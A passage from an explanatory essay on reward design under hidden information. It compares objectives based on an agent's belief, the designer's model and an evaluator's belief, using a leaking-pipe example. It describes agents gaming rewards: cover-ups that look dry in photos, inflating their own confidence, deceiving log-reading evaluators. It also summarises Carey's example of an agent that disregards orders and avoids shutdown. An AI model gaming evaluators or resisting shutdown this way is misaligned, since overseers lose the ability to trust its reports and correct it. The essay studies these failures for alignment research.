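Without such a bonus, information increases reward only through later actions, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may include the penalty for a test but miss its benefit. A belief reward credits the agent for the test immediately.

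In the freezer example, suppose the agent's reward is information gain, the expected fall in entropy. The agent's entropy is about 0.69 nats before the reading and averages about 0.48 after it, so the expected gain is about 0.21 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If one nat counts as one unit of reward, the agent will take the reading whenever the penalty for doing so is below 0.21, even if it can't look far enough ahead to see that the reading might save the food.

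Defining the objective over the agent's posterior suits tasks whose purpose is to find something out. Someone who commissions a bridge survey wants a well-founded belief about the bridge's condition, and the surveyor can measure progress towards that belief without knowing the truth in advance. Cooper and Velasquez give fault detection and medical screening as examples, since every test uses resources and every missed fault causes harm.

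Such tasks also limit an obvious way of abusing the reward, which is to gain certainty by changing the hidden state. A freezer agent rewarded for certainty could remove all 0.69 nats of uncertainty by unplugging the freezer for good, but a surveyor's measurements don't normally affect whether a bridge has cracks. Cooper and Velasquez restrict their bonus to observation actions, which leave the hidden state unchanged.

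The designer still has to decide how much reward a nat is worth. With the weight above, the agent would pay up to 0.21 for a reading even if nobody cared whether the freezer worked. Cooper and Velasquez derive a weight of 1 from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as parts of a single inference problem. They report that this weight matched or outperformed planning on reward alone over the same number of steps. But in a comparison across five test environments, a weight of 1 earned the most reward in two and a weight of 0.5 earned the most in the other three. The effect of a given weight also depends on the units of reward, because pricing the work in pence instead of pounds would make each nat count for a hundredth as much.

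### Delivering coffee with an unreliable detector

Many tasks consist of steps that the agent has to complete in order. An office robot might have to fetch coffee and then take it to the office, so it earns no reward for arriving without the coffee. A reward machine is a small automaton whose states record progress on such a task. It moves between states when certain events occur, and some of these moves give the agent a reward.

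Its designer usually assumes that the robot detects events perfectly. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, drop that assumption. Their robot keeps a belief $b_t(u)$ over the machine's states. Write $P(L)$ for the probability, given the latest detector outputs, that the set of events $L$ occurred, and $\delta(u,L)$ for the state that the machine moves to from $u$ after those events. The robot updates its belief by adding up every way of reaching each state:

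$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,L} P(L)\, b_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(u,L) = u'].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The belief reward weights the machine's reward for each move, $r(u,u')$, by the probability of that move:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{u,u',L} P(L)\, b_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(u,L) = u']\, r(u,u').$$

Suppose the machine pays 1 for entering the accepting state $A$, which means success, and −1 for entering the rejecting state $R$, which means that the task can no longer succeed. Every other move pays 0. Parac and colleagues prove that the formula then reduces to

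$$\tilde r_t = \left[b_{t+1}(A) - b_t(A)\right] - \left[b_{t+1}(R) - b_t(R)\right].$$

The proof relies on the machine never leaving $A$ or $R$. The belief in $A$ can grow only by the probability of entering $A$ at this step, and the same probability determines how much positive reward the robot receives. The argument for $R$ is the same with the sign reversed. If both beliefs start at zero, the differences over an undiscounted episode add up to the robot's final belief that it has succeeded minus its final belief that it has failed.

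The paper's coffee example uses a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Because most squares have no coffee, many of its detections are still false. If the robot visited every square 100 times, the detector would fire correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so a detection means coffee with probability 198/304, or about 0.65.

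Suppose the detector fires and the robot then goes to the office, which it recognises without error. The table rounds the probabilities and leaves out the rejecting state.

| Moment | No coffee yet | Has coffee | Delivered | Belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Coffee detector fires | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot reaches the office | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The true reward is 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 otherwise. Over many deliveries, a belief reward of 0.65 equals the average true reward if coffee detections are correct 65% of the time. If the office detector is as noisy as the coffee detector, an office detection is correct with a probability of only about 0.48, because there is just one office square. The belief reward for the delivery then falls to about 0.31.

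In this method, the policy learns from the belief reward instead of the environment's reward. In the paper's pseudocode, the environment returns the robot's next position and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Parac and colleagues add a shaping reward for apparent progress towards the accepting state, which speeds up learning.

They tested the method on office tasks and on a simulation in which the agent has to touch coloured balls in a set order, with confidence in the noisy detections set at 100%, 90% or 80%. The method generally did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten reward machine, though it took longer to learn and did worse on the hardest office task at 80%. A recurrent neural network without a reward machine failed all three office tasks. Using beliefs also meant the designer didn't have to choose a confidence cut-off for accepting detections. At 80% confidence,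 a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event and made learning impossible.

These results show that an agent can learn useful behaviour from a reward computed from its own belief, but not that it can do so when nobody ever learns the truth. The method assumes an error-free signal of when an episode has ended and whether the robot reached the goal, perhaps from a human supervisor. The robot uses this signal to decide when to learn a new reward machine. Since the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, anyone with that signal could have computed the true reward directly. The customer with the leaking pipe has no such signal on the day of the repair.

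### When the agent is sincerely wrong

The main objection to using the agent's posterior is that the agent may be wrong in good faith. This can easily happen to the coffee robot. Parac and colleagues consider a case where it stays on the same square while the detector fires two more times. The update treats each detection as independent evidence of coffee, so the robot's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. But the repeated readings come from the same square and may repeat the same mistake, in which case the robot has learned nothing new.

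The robot's reward for reaching the office rises with its belief, from 0.65 to 0.96. A robot that learns by trial and error therefore has a reason to wait beside the detector before making its delivery. Later readings can't correct the mistake either, because this machine has no move from "has coffee" back to "no coffee yet", so a silent detector leaves the belief in "has coffee" almost unchanged.

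The detector's figure of 0.65 also ignores the robot's position, which the robot observes and could use to form a better-informed estimate. The figure depends only on whether the detector fired and on how common coffee is across the grid. A robot that has learned the way to a real coffee machine therefore gets the same 0.65 as one that has found a square where the detector regularly misfires. Using this prior amounts to an assumption about the robot's policy, namely that it visits all squares equally often.

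*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar belief without making it the objective. Its example is a mining robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. On one square that holds only pyrite, the robot gives gold a probability of 0.6. If its reward were its own belief, it would earn 0.6 for delivering pyrite from that square, or 0.84 if it dug there twice and treated the digs as independent chances of finding gold.

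Li and colleagues instead give the robot's belief to the policy as an input and train it on the true reward. Delivering pyrite then earns nothing, so the robot can learn to avoid that square however promising it looks. They prove that replacing the model behind the belief doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, though a poor model may slow learning. If the belief supplied the reward, a poor model would also change the goal. Their method needs the true reward during training, however, and a belief-based reward is most useful when nobody has it.

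The practical effect of such errors is less clear. Parac and colleagues report that double counting had little effect in their experiments, but one of their tests shows that a related error can do real damage. When all the relevant detectors were noisy, the robot with the correct handwritten machine did worse than the robot that had learned its own. With the handwritten machine, each step slightly increased the robot's belief that it had finished, even if it had done nothing useful. The method ends an episode once the combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5, so some episodes stopped too early. With the learned machine, this false confidence grew more slowly.

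A defender of the agent's posterior can reply that a wrong model does harm under any reward, because the agent plans with it. The agent that thinks cover-ups stop 85% of leaks will start by covering them up even if it receives the true reward. This holds for the agent's first few jobs, but after that, true rewards would average 0.1 for cover-ups and 0.6 for repairs, and the agent could learn from the difference. A reward computed from its own belief stays at 0.75 for a cover-up unless the agent's observations correct that belief, because the reward adds no information about the pipes.

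So it matters how the agent learns its model. If the model learns only by predicting observations, a surprising leak makes it more accurate, even when this lowers the agent's reward. If training to raise the reward can also change the model, it can succeed by making the agent more optimistic. Training a language model on its own confidence carries the same risk. Claim 9 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what an agent has reason to do when choosing its actions, and here the training procedure changes the belief directly.

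## The case for the designer's model

A reward that doesn't depend on the agent's belief can't rise merely because the agent becomes more optimistic. The agent that thinks covers stop 85% of leaks scores a cover-up at 0.75 by its own belief. If further training pushed that belief to 100%, the score would rise to 0.9, although the covered pipes would leak as often as before. A designer whose model has the true success rate would score the cover-up at 0.1 before and after that training.

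The argument for the designer's model is that a performance standard should not depend on the beliefs of the agent it measures, because a higher score could then reflect either better performance or just more confidence.

### Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

Marklund and colleagues make this argument when they explain what the prior in their definition of performance represents. Researchers often treat such a prior as the agent's initial belief. The paper cites as an example 2016 work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this game, the agent is a robot that has to learn the reward from the actions of a person who knows it.

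But somebody has to give the robot that belief. Marklund and colleagues point out that the prior is then part of the algorithm and helps determine the policy. Because the prior is part of what is being evaluated, it can't also be the standard for evaluating it. An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), treated the environment and the reward as random because the agent doesn't know them, while the later paper treats them as random because the designer doesn't know them.

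The change matters because the later paper compares an agent's expected return with two reference values. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is the expected return from a simple course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. In the paper's grid example these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent with an expected return of 3.9 would have destroyed half of the value the designer could expect without it. The comparison is meaningful only if all three numbers are computed from the same prior. An agent that was sure of its plans would expect a high return from them, however much damage they did.

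This argument rules out the agent's prior, but it doesn't show that the designer's is the only alternative. Marklund and colleagues accept that a third party's beliefs would also serve. The designer has a practical claim because it decides whether to deploy the agent, and the designer's preferences define the return. But an auditor who knew more about old plumbing would make a better forecast.

The designer's belief also differs from the program the designer writes. In the corroded pipes example, an inspection could reduce the designer's empirical uncertainty about how often old joints fail, but only more work on the program can reduce the program's specification uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues treat all uncertainty about the reward as specification uncertainty. They assume that people could write down their own preferences if they had enough time, which requires those preferences to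 be settled enough to write down.

Both kinds of uncertainty affect what the designer expects, but the finished program may contain neither. The designer may regard a success rate of 0.9 as a guess, while the program uses it as the true rate. An evaluation can use the designer's doubts about that rate, but an agent trained on the program's output gets only the 0.9.

### What the designer can observe

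The designer may also see things that the agent doesn't. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) allow for this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which analyses Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They represent a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. A reward function on single steps can express that ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms.

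Four of these are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns time. If the same step $t$ comes before either of two histories, it must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that doesn't depend on the histories. The value of a step followed by a history $h$ is then

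$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The paper first proves this for preferences over the agent's own observations and actions. It then extends the result to "objective goals", which are preferences over the designer's observations. Those observations may include everything the agent sees and does, and more. The designer computes a reward from its latest observation, applies the discount and sends the agent the resulting number, so the agent needn't see the observation itself.

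Suppose the designer opens the wall in spring and checks the joint. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for a sound joint, so the agent has the true-state objective even though it never sees the joint. But the theorem applies equally to a designer who has only the photo. That designer can only assign a fixed reward to each kind of photo, and no such assignment makes the repair score higher than the cover-up. An observation that also recorded which job the agent did would solve this, as the itemised bill did for the evaluator.

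The theorem therefore guarantees a reward that matches the designer's preferences over what the designer observes, but those observations may not reveal the hidden state.

Richer observations can help with the fifth axiom. For the coffee robot, arriving at the office is valuable only if it has already collected coffee. A factor $\gamma(t)$ fits this goal if the observation includes whether the robot is carrying coffee, but not if it contains only the robot's position. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same remedy for a goal that penalises variable returns.

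Better observations don't help with every goal. Suppose a designer wants the cheapest work that fixes at least half of the pipes on average. Repairing every pipe meets this requirement, but covering every pipe doesn't, so the designer prefers repairs. Now suppose half the jobs will be repairs regardless, and the designer chooses only for the other half. Repairing those too fixes 90% of pipes at an average cost of 0.3, while covering them fixes 55% at an average cost of 0.2. Both options meet the requirement, so the designer now prefers cover-ups because they are cheaper. This reversal breaks the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can break independence and continuity. No single reward function can express such a goal, whoever computes it.

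### A designer who wrote the rules

The designer's model is most reliable when the designer built the world it describes. The programmer of a simulator knows how the simulator sets the hidden facts and generates observations from them, so the prior and likelihood are correct by construction.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, use this to train agents that tend to answer before they have enough evidence. In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups until it decides to name one. After each observation, the simulator computes the exact posterior over the hidden fact $\theta$:

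$$P(\theta \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(o_k \mid \theta, a_1, \dots, a_k).$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, and each factor in the product is the likelihood of an observation given $\theta$ and the actions so far. This is the designer's model applied to the agent's history. If cups 1 and 3 don't hide the red cylinder, cups 2 and 4 each hide it with probability one half.

The simulator uses the posterior to value every possible action. The value of an answer is the logarithm of its discounted chance of being right. The value of lifting a cup is the average value of the posteriors that could result, calculated by looking a few steps ahead. The simulator uses these values to construct a "teacher" policy, and rewards the agent more for actions that are more probable under that policy. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores −7.42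 even if the cylinder is there.

The simulator also has the cylinder's position, so it could reward the agent just for answering correctly. That would also favour another lift on average, because a guess is right only half the time. But a lucky guess would get the same reward as a well-supported answer, and an agent that failed on every attempt would have nothing to learn from. Sin and colleagues measured this second problem with GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. After 50 updates, 18.8% to 53.1% of its groups of attempts gave no learning signal.

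They trained three small vision-language models on seven hidden-information tasks, including Minesweeper and the cups, and tested them on 756 unseen games of the same kinds (HiddenGames). They also tested the models on two benchmarks held out of training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window and has at most 35 moves before it must answer. RoboQuest has ten household robot tasks for which nobody can compute the exact posterior. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended with the right answer, averaged over the three models.

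| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, but the model states its belief before acting | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Rewarded for correct answers, plus a judge's score for stated beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| Rewarded by the simulator's posterior | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| The teacher itself | 97.5 | 100 | – |

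The judge in the fourth row was a language model that knew the hidden answer, so it could penalize an agent for correctly concluding from the evidence that two cups were still possible, and reward one that happened to name the right cup. For one model, training with the judge took 1.6 times as many GPU-hours as training with the posterior.

The RoboQuest result is the best evidence here for the designer's position. The designer's model was available only in training, but the agents still did better on tasks the model didn't cover.

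The trained agents improved because they waited for more evidence. Before each action, the agent wrote a line listing the answers it still considered possible. This line did not affect the reward, but the researchers could compare it with the evidence. When the evidence was insufficient and the line listed several answers, the trained agents still answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns, compared with 3% to 68% for untrained models that wrote the same kind of line. The trained agents' lines were not consistently more accurate, and their searches were no more informative per step.

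Rewarding the line itself didn't help. In a test with one of the models, adding a reward for accurate lines left accuracy on HiddenGames almost unchanged but lowered it from 55.5% to 45.8% on RoboQuest. The model also answered too early more often. On HiddenGames turns where its line named a single possibility but the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward. Training with a reward for the line alone lowered its RoboQuest accuracy from 34.0% to 19.7%.

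The exact posterior also has a weakness as a standard for agents that read their evidence badly, because it represents what a perfect reader would conclude from their observations. On HiddenGames, trained agents still answered wrongly about a third of the time when they had gathered enough evidence to settle the answer. Sin and colleagues partly allow for this by including the agent's measured accuracy in the value of answering, which gives an agent with unreliable answers more reason to keep looking. The standard therefore depends partly on the agent's accuracy, but not on its confidence.

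The method needs a known prior and a known likelihood for each observation. Many games and simulated household tasks meet this condition. For a repair in a real building, the designer would have to estimate both.

### When the intended reward is hidden too

In the cups task, everyone agrees on what counts as success. With a customer, the designer may be unsure even of that, and the intended reward becomes part of the hidden state. Suppose the designer considers two possibilities. The customer may want a pipe that is fixed, or may only want it to look dry in the photo, perhaps because they are moving out tomorrow. After costs, the two jobs are worth:

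| What the customer wants | Proper repair | Cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pipe | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A dry photo | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The agent can learn about the customer's wishes from orders, but only with a likelihood, supplied by the designer, that says how orders depend on wishes. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually give good orders but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(o \mid \theta) \propto \exp\!\left(Q(o;\theta)/\beta\right).$$

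Here $\theta$ is what the customer wants, $Q$ is the value of the ordered action, and $\beta$ is larger for people who make more mistakes.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the customer only wants a dry photo, and the customer orders a cover-up. If the designer has set $\beta$ to 0.25, the order raises that probability to 0.87. The cover-up is then worth 0.79 on average, more than the repair's 0.6, so the agent obeys. If the designer has set $\beta$ to 2, the probability rises only to 0.55. The cover-up is then worth 0.54, less than the repair, so the agent does the repair instead.

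The agent has no record of the customer's true wishes, so it can't check either setting. More orders would help only under further assumptions, for instance that the customer's rate of mistakes stays the same. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the Boltzmann model also doesn't describe orders the agent has tampered with. The paper's alternative is for the agent to predict which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can observe installed reward functions, so it can learn the process that produces them if that process is stable, but the prediction may take a lot of computation.

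*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot gains and loses by interpreting orders as evidence about the reward. If the robot's model is right, acting on the posterior mean of the reward does at least as well on average as always obeying, because the robot can still obey and departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never gives a bad order.

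An incomplete model can make the robot ignore a good order. In one of the paper's examples, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. No weights make the middle action the best, so if the person orders it because of a third feature the designer left out, the robot will never carry out the order.

Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys less than it should when its model of the person's reward is missing features, and that simply obeying may then be better. When the model has superfluous features, the robot obeys more and still does better than if it always obeyed, so a designer in doubt should include more features. If the designer gets the person's error rate wrong, a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate (the reward that makes the orders most probable) still acts as it would with the right rate, but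 a robot that uses the posterior mean may not.

The maximum-likelihood robot also provides a way to detect missing features. If its model is complete, it should nearly always obey the first order it receives, so a refusal suggests that the model lacks something. This test doesn't require knowing the true reward.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm an undetected error can do. In his simplest game, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, but the agent doesn't. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Its model implies that an order for the safe action must be a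 mistake, so the order gives it no reason to reconsider.

In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. The person then loses 50, while the agent's own reward function gives 54. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result for the person is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects a better result from continuing. If its programmers hard-code it to obey that order, the person can get an average result of 0.9 by ordering the safe route and then a shutdown. If the agent can avoid the point at which the order takes effect, the average result is negative again.

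Carey can calculate these losses because his prior covers both what the person wants and the mistakes programmers may make. He uses it to judge the agent from outside, as Marklund and colleagues recommend. The agent's own prior doesn't include the possibility of a sign error, so more orders don't bring its posterior closer to the truth. Carey's examples are small and he chose the numbers to make the point, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

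### Letting the designer change its mind

Designers can reply that they needn't treat the first reward they write as final. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designer had particular test environments in mind and chose a reward that works well there. Let $w$ be the written reward, $r$ a candidate for the intended reward, $M$ the test environment, and $V_r(\pi_w, M)$ the value, judged by $r$, of the behaviour that $w$ produces in $M$. Then

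$$P(r \mid w, M) \propto P(r)\,P(w \mid r, M), \qquad P(w \mid r, M) \propto \exp\!\left(V_r(\pi_w, M)/\beta\right).$$

Suppose the designer rewards dry photos and tests the agent in a workshop without covers. There the agent can get a dry photo only by repairing the pipe, so the reward works equally well whether the customer wants a fixed pipe or a dry photo. If the designer considered only these two rewards and began with even odds, the odds stay even. When the agent later works in a home with covers, the written reward, taken literally, favours the cover-up by 0.9 to 0.6. But averaged over the two possible intentions, the cover-up is worth 0.5 and the repair 0.6, so the agent repairs the pipe.

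That choice depends on the prior. If the designer had started with a probability above 0.625 that only the photo matters, the agent would have covered the leak, and the workshop test would not have changed this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general limit on how much an agent can learn from one of a person's actions. Suppose $k$ actions are equally good for the person's real goal, and all of them are also among the $m$ best actions for another goal. If the agent starts with even odds on the two goals and the person picks at random among the best actions, one observation can raise the agent's belief in the real goal to at most $m/(k+m)$. In the workshop, repair is the only good action for either goal, so $k$ and $m$ are both 1 and the belief stays at one half.

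An agent can reduce its dependence on the prior by planning for the worst plausible intention. It then always does the repair, because the repair is worth 0.6 under both intentions. A customer who wanted only the photo gets 0.6 instead of 0.9, and with a longer list of possible intentions, a cautious agent may find no action safe enough. Finding the probability that the designer would write a particular reward also takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to work out how it would have behaved under every other reward the designer might have written.

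The posterior also contains no information about the designer's wishes beyond what is in the prior and the written reward. If the agent simply averages the candidate rewards, it gets another fixed reward function. In their earlier paper, Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed reward on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the reward carries a very large amount of information about what the designer wants. They measure this information as the mutual information between the intended and implemented rewards, which can't exceed the number of bits in the designer's message. Under those conditions, a designer who wants a safer reward has to provide more information or limit what the agent can do.

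Assisted reward design, which Jerry He and Anca Dragan proposed in 2021, looks for environments that would reveal the most about the intended reward and shows them to the designer before deployment. For the pipe agent, it might propose a home where covers are available. The designer would see the agent cover a leak and would then revise the reward. In a simplified driving task, this method improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than waiting for the designer to come across failures.

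The designer has to spend time on each case and be able to judge it. If the simulator shows only the photo, the designer may approve of the cover-up. The cases also come only from environments that the designer's simulator can produce. If the simulator leaves out slow corrosion, the cases can't include a building whose joints fail in winter, and the designer will learn of the omission only when real pipes leak.

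## The case for the evaluator's belief

When a joint fails in winter, the customer is usually the one who finds out. Even customers who know nothing about corrosion can then call the plumber back, ask for a different kind of photo and stop trusting the old kind, whereas a designer's model stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

For many tasks, nobody has a model to rewrite. Sin and colleagues could compute an exact posterior because they had written the games themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) covers the more common case, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. An agent that does a task in an unexpected way may have found what the user hoped for or exploited a bug in a simulator. The paper argues that the agent has to understand what the user intended in order to tell these apart.

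People can often judge which outcome looks better without being able to explain how. A customer who sees photos of two finished jobs can say which looks better without stating a prior or a likelihood. For many tasks, judgements like this are the only training signal available.

Using the evaluator's belief also keeps people in control of how the agent is judged. If the agent and the customer disagree about whether a pipe is fixed, $J_A$ scores the job by the agent's belief and $J_E$ by the customer's. The customer may well be wrong, but can look for more evidence and score later jobs by the corrected belief. Under $J_A$, what the customer learns doesn't affect any score until someone adds it to the agent's model.

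Learning more doesn't always help the evaluator, though. In the pipe example, the repair never scored higher than the cover-up, however suspiciously the evaluator read dry photos. An evaluator who learns that covers hide leaks has to ask for different evidence, such as a photo with the cover off.

### Approving actions instead of results

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents is a well-known case for relying on the evaluator. In the design, as described in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, which is how good the human operator would judge $a$ to be after reflecting on it. A goal-directed agent instead maximises a utility function $U$ that its designer writes.

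Christiano argues that an evaluator would need to be extremely intelligent to judge everything a very capable agent might bring about, but that judging the agent's next action is easier. People could therefore start with simple agents and ordinary evaluators and improve both together. The agent also wouldn't lock in its designer's mistakes, because it would change how it reasons whenever the evaluator approved of the change.

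He also expects mistakes to do less damage. If an apathetic evaluator rated actions carelessly, the agent would do half-hearted work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong utility function would pursue the wrong goal with all its skill and might conceal the problem.

The drawback of using the evaluator's belief is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both it and the evaluator, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the work. An agent trying to win at chess, for example, should play good moves even if its evaluator would think them bad.

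The agent's choice also depends on the scale of the ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the evaluator knows whether it will. Suppose the evaluator rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the evaluator instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9 and the agent takes another route.

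Approval of an action, $V(a)$, helps with the leaking pipe because the evaluator knows which action they are judging. $J_E$ instead scores the evidence that a job leaves behind, so the evaluator has to guess what the agent did. When judging the action itself, an evaluator who knew the true success rates and costs would approve of the repair.

This advantage depends on how the agent learns what the evaluator would approve of. If it learns from ratings of photos, it will predict a high rating for covering the leak and again prefer the cover-up. The same happens if the agent proposes only to "stop the leak", or if the evaluator doesn't know that a cover can hide a leak.

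Christiano recognises that an evaluator may rate an action highly because they don't understand it, and that an agent maximising approval might find such actions. He proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed as well. An agent that needed approval for each step of its reasoning would not look for errors in the ratings. But nobody approves the internal steps of a neural network trained on ratings. Christiano at first doubted that a black-box search could produce approval-directed agents. He later thought it probably could, but regarded this as the main problem he still had to work on.

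### When the observer's belief is the goal

In some tasks, the agent is supposed to change the observer's belief. Suppose a workshop robot is fetching a tool from either the left or the right shelf, and a colleague needs to know which way to step aside. Roboticists call motion legible if it makes the robot's goal easy to infer.

Miura and Zilberstein introduced the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP) in 2021. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes it as having the usual states, actions, transitions and discount, plus a set $\Theta$ of "types", such as the goals the agent might have. A function gives the observer's assumed belief $b_O$ over those types after any history of states and actions. The agent's reward is $R(s,a,b_O)$, so it depends directly on that belief.

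The agent needs a model of how the observer reasons. Miura and Zilberstein usually assume that the observer applies the Boltzmann model to the agent, expecting an agent of type $\theta$ to choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau)$. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of the action for an agent with that goal, and $\tau$ is larger if the observer expects more lapses. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the type from the actions. The Boltzmann model is a policy assumption that the agent here attributes to the observer.

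Suppose the robot can begin by veering left, going straight or veering right. It can reach the left shelf in 4 steps if it starts by veering left or going straight, and in 6 if it starts by veering right. For the right shelf, the step counts for veering left and veering right are swapped. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and $\tau$ is 1, the observer expects a robot bound for the left shelf to veer left with probability 0.47, and one bound for the right shelf to do so with probability 0.06. Starting from even odds, seeing the robot veer left raises the observer's belief in the left shelf to 0.88. Going straight is an equally short way to the left shelf, but it leaves that belief at one half, so it doesn't help the colleague work out where to stand.

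A legibility reward captures this difference. Miura and Zilberstein define it as the negative of the distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which puts probability 1 on the true goal. The distance is 0.17 if the robot veers left and 0.71 if it goes straight, so the robot veers left.

The original OAMDP assumes that the observer sees every state and action. Lepers and colleagues drop that assumption in the PO-OAMDP, where the observer receives only observations, so its belief $b_O$ is about the state. The observer updates this belief much as an evaluator reading a log does, except that it expects one particular policy instead of having a prior over many. The agent knows the full state and what the observer has seen, so it can track the observer's belief and plan with the pair $(s,b_O)$. If cabinets hide the direct route, the robot can take a longer path where the colleague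 can see it. The hidden fact can also change during the run, for instance if the robot switches shelves halfway.

These tasks show that an observer's belief can be a sensible objective, but they give $J_E$ less support than they might seem to, because a legibility reward compares the observer's belief with the truth and $J_E$ does not. A robot bound for the left shelf loses legibility reward if its colleague becomes sure that it is going right. $J_E$ gives the same score to an accurate high estimate and an inaccurate one.

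Some observer-aware rewards also don't depend on whether the observer's belief is true. For "explicable" behaviour, Miura and Zilberstein penalise the agent according to the probability the observer assigns to it acting at random. An agent can avoid that penalty by looking purposeful, whatever its actual purpose is.

The robot also has only a model of its colleague's belief, which is the hidden state in this task, and its reward depends on that model. If the colleague thinks the robot veered left to avoid a wet patch, the robot still counts the motion as legible.

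### What training on comparisons rewards

Most evaluators want an actual outcome, such as working software or a dry cellar, rather than a belief that they have it, but they give feedback on what they can see. Lang and colleagues analyse what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this feedback as though the evaluator had seen everything.

In their model, the evaluator compares pairs of runs. An evaluator who saw both runs completely would prefer $x$ to $x'$ with probability

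$$P(x \succ x') = \sigma\!\left(k\,[G(x)-G(x')]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with a larger $k$ for an evaluator who makes fewer mistakes. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and larger differences in return give probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference, so with enough comparisons the training procedure can recover every return up to a constant. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

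An evaluator who sees only a log has to estimate the return. Lang and colleagues collect the evaluator's beliefs in a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each possible log $e$ and a column for each possible run $x$. The entry $B(x \mid e)$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to run $x$ after reading log $e$. Multiplying $\mathbf{B}$ by the vector of true returns gives the evaluator's estimated return for each log. The evaluator then compares these estimates as if they were the true returns.

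The standard training procedure doesn't know about $\mathbf{B}$ (one that did could correct some of the resulting errors). It attributes the evaluator's estimates to the runs that produced the logs, and so infers the return as it looks to the evaluator:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x) \sum_{x'} B(x' \mid e)\,G(x').$$

The agent then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the runs that its policy produces. $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the same quantity as $J_E$, and it would equal $J$ if the evaluator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly.

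The claim that training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ assumes unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, so a given state always produces the same observation. If the same run could produce different logs, the evaluator's preference between two runs would average over several values of $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, the procedure couldn't in general recover the difference between the average estimates from that average. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

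### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes about each run with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

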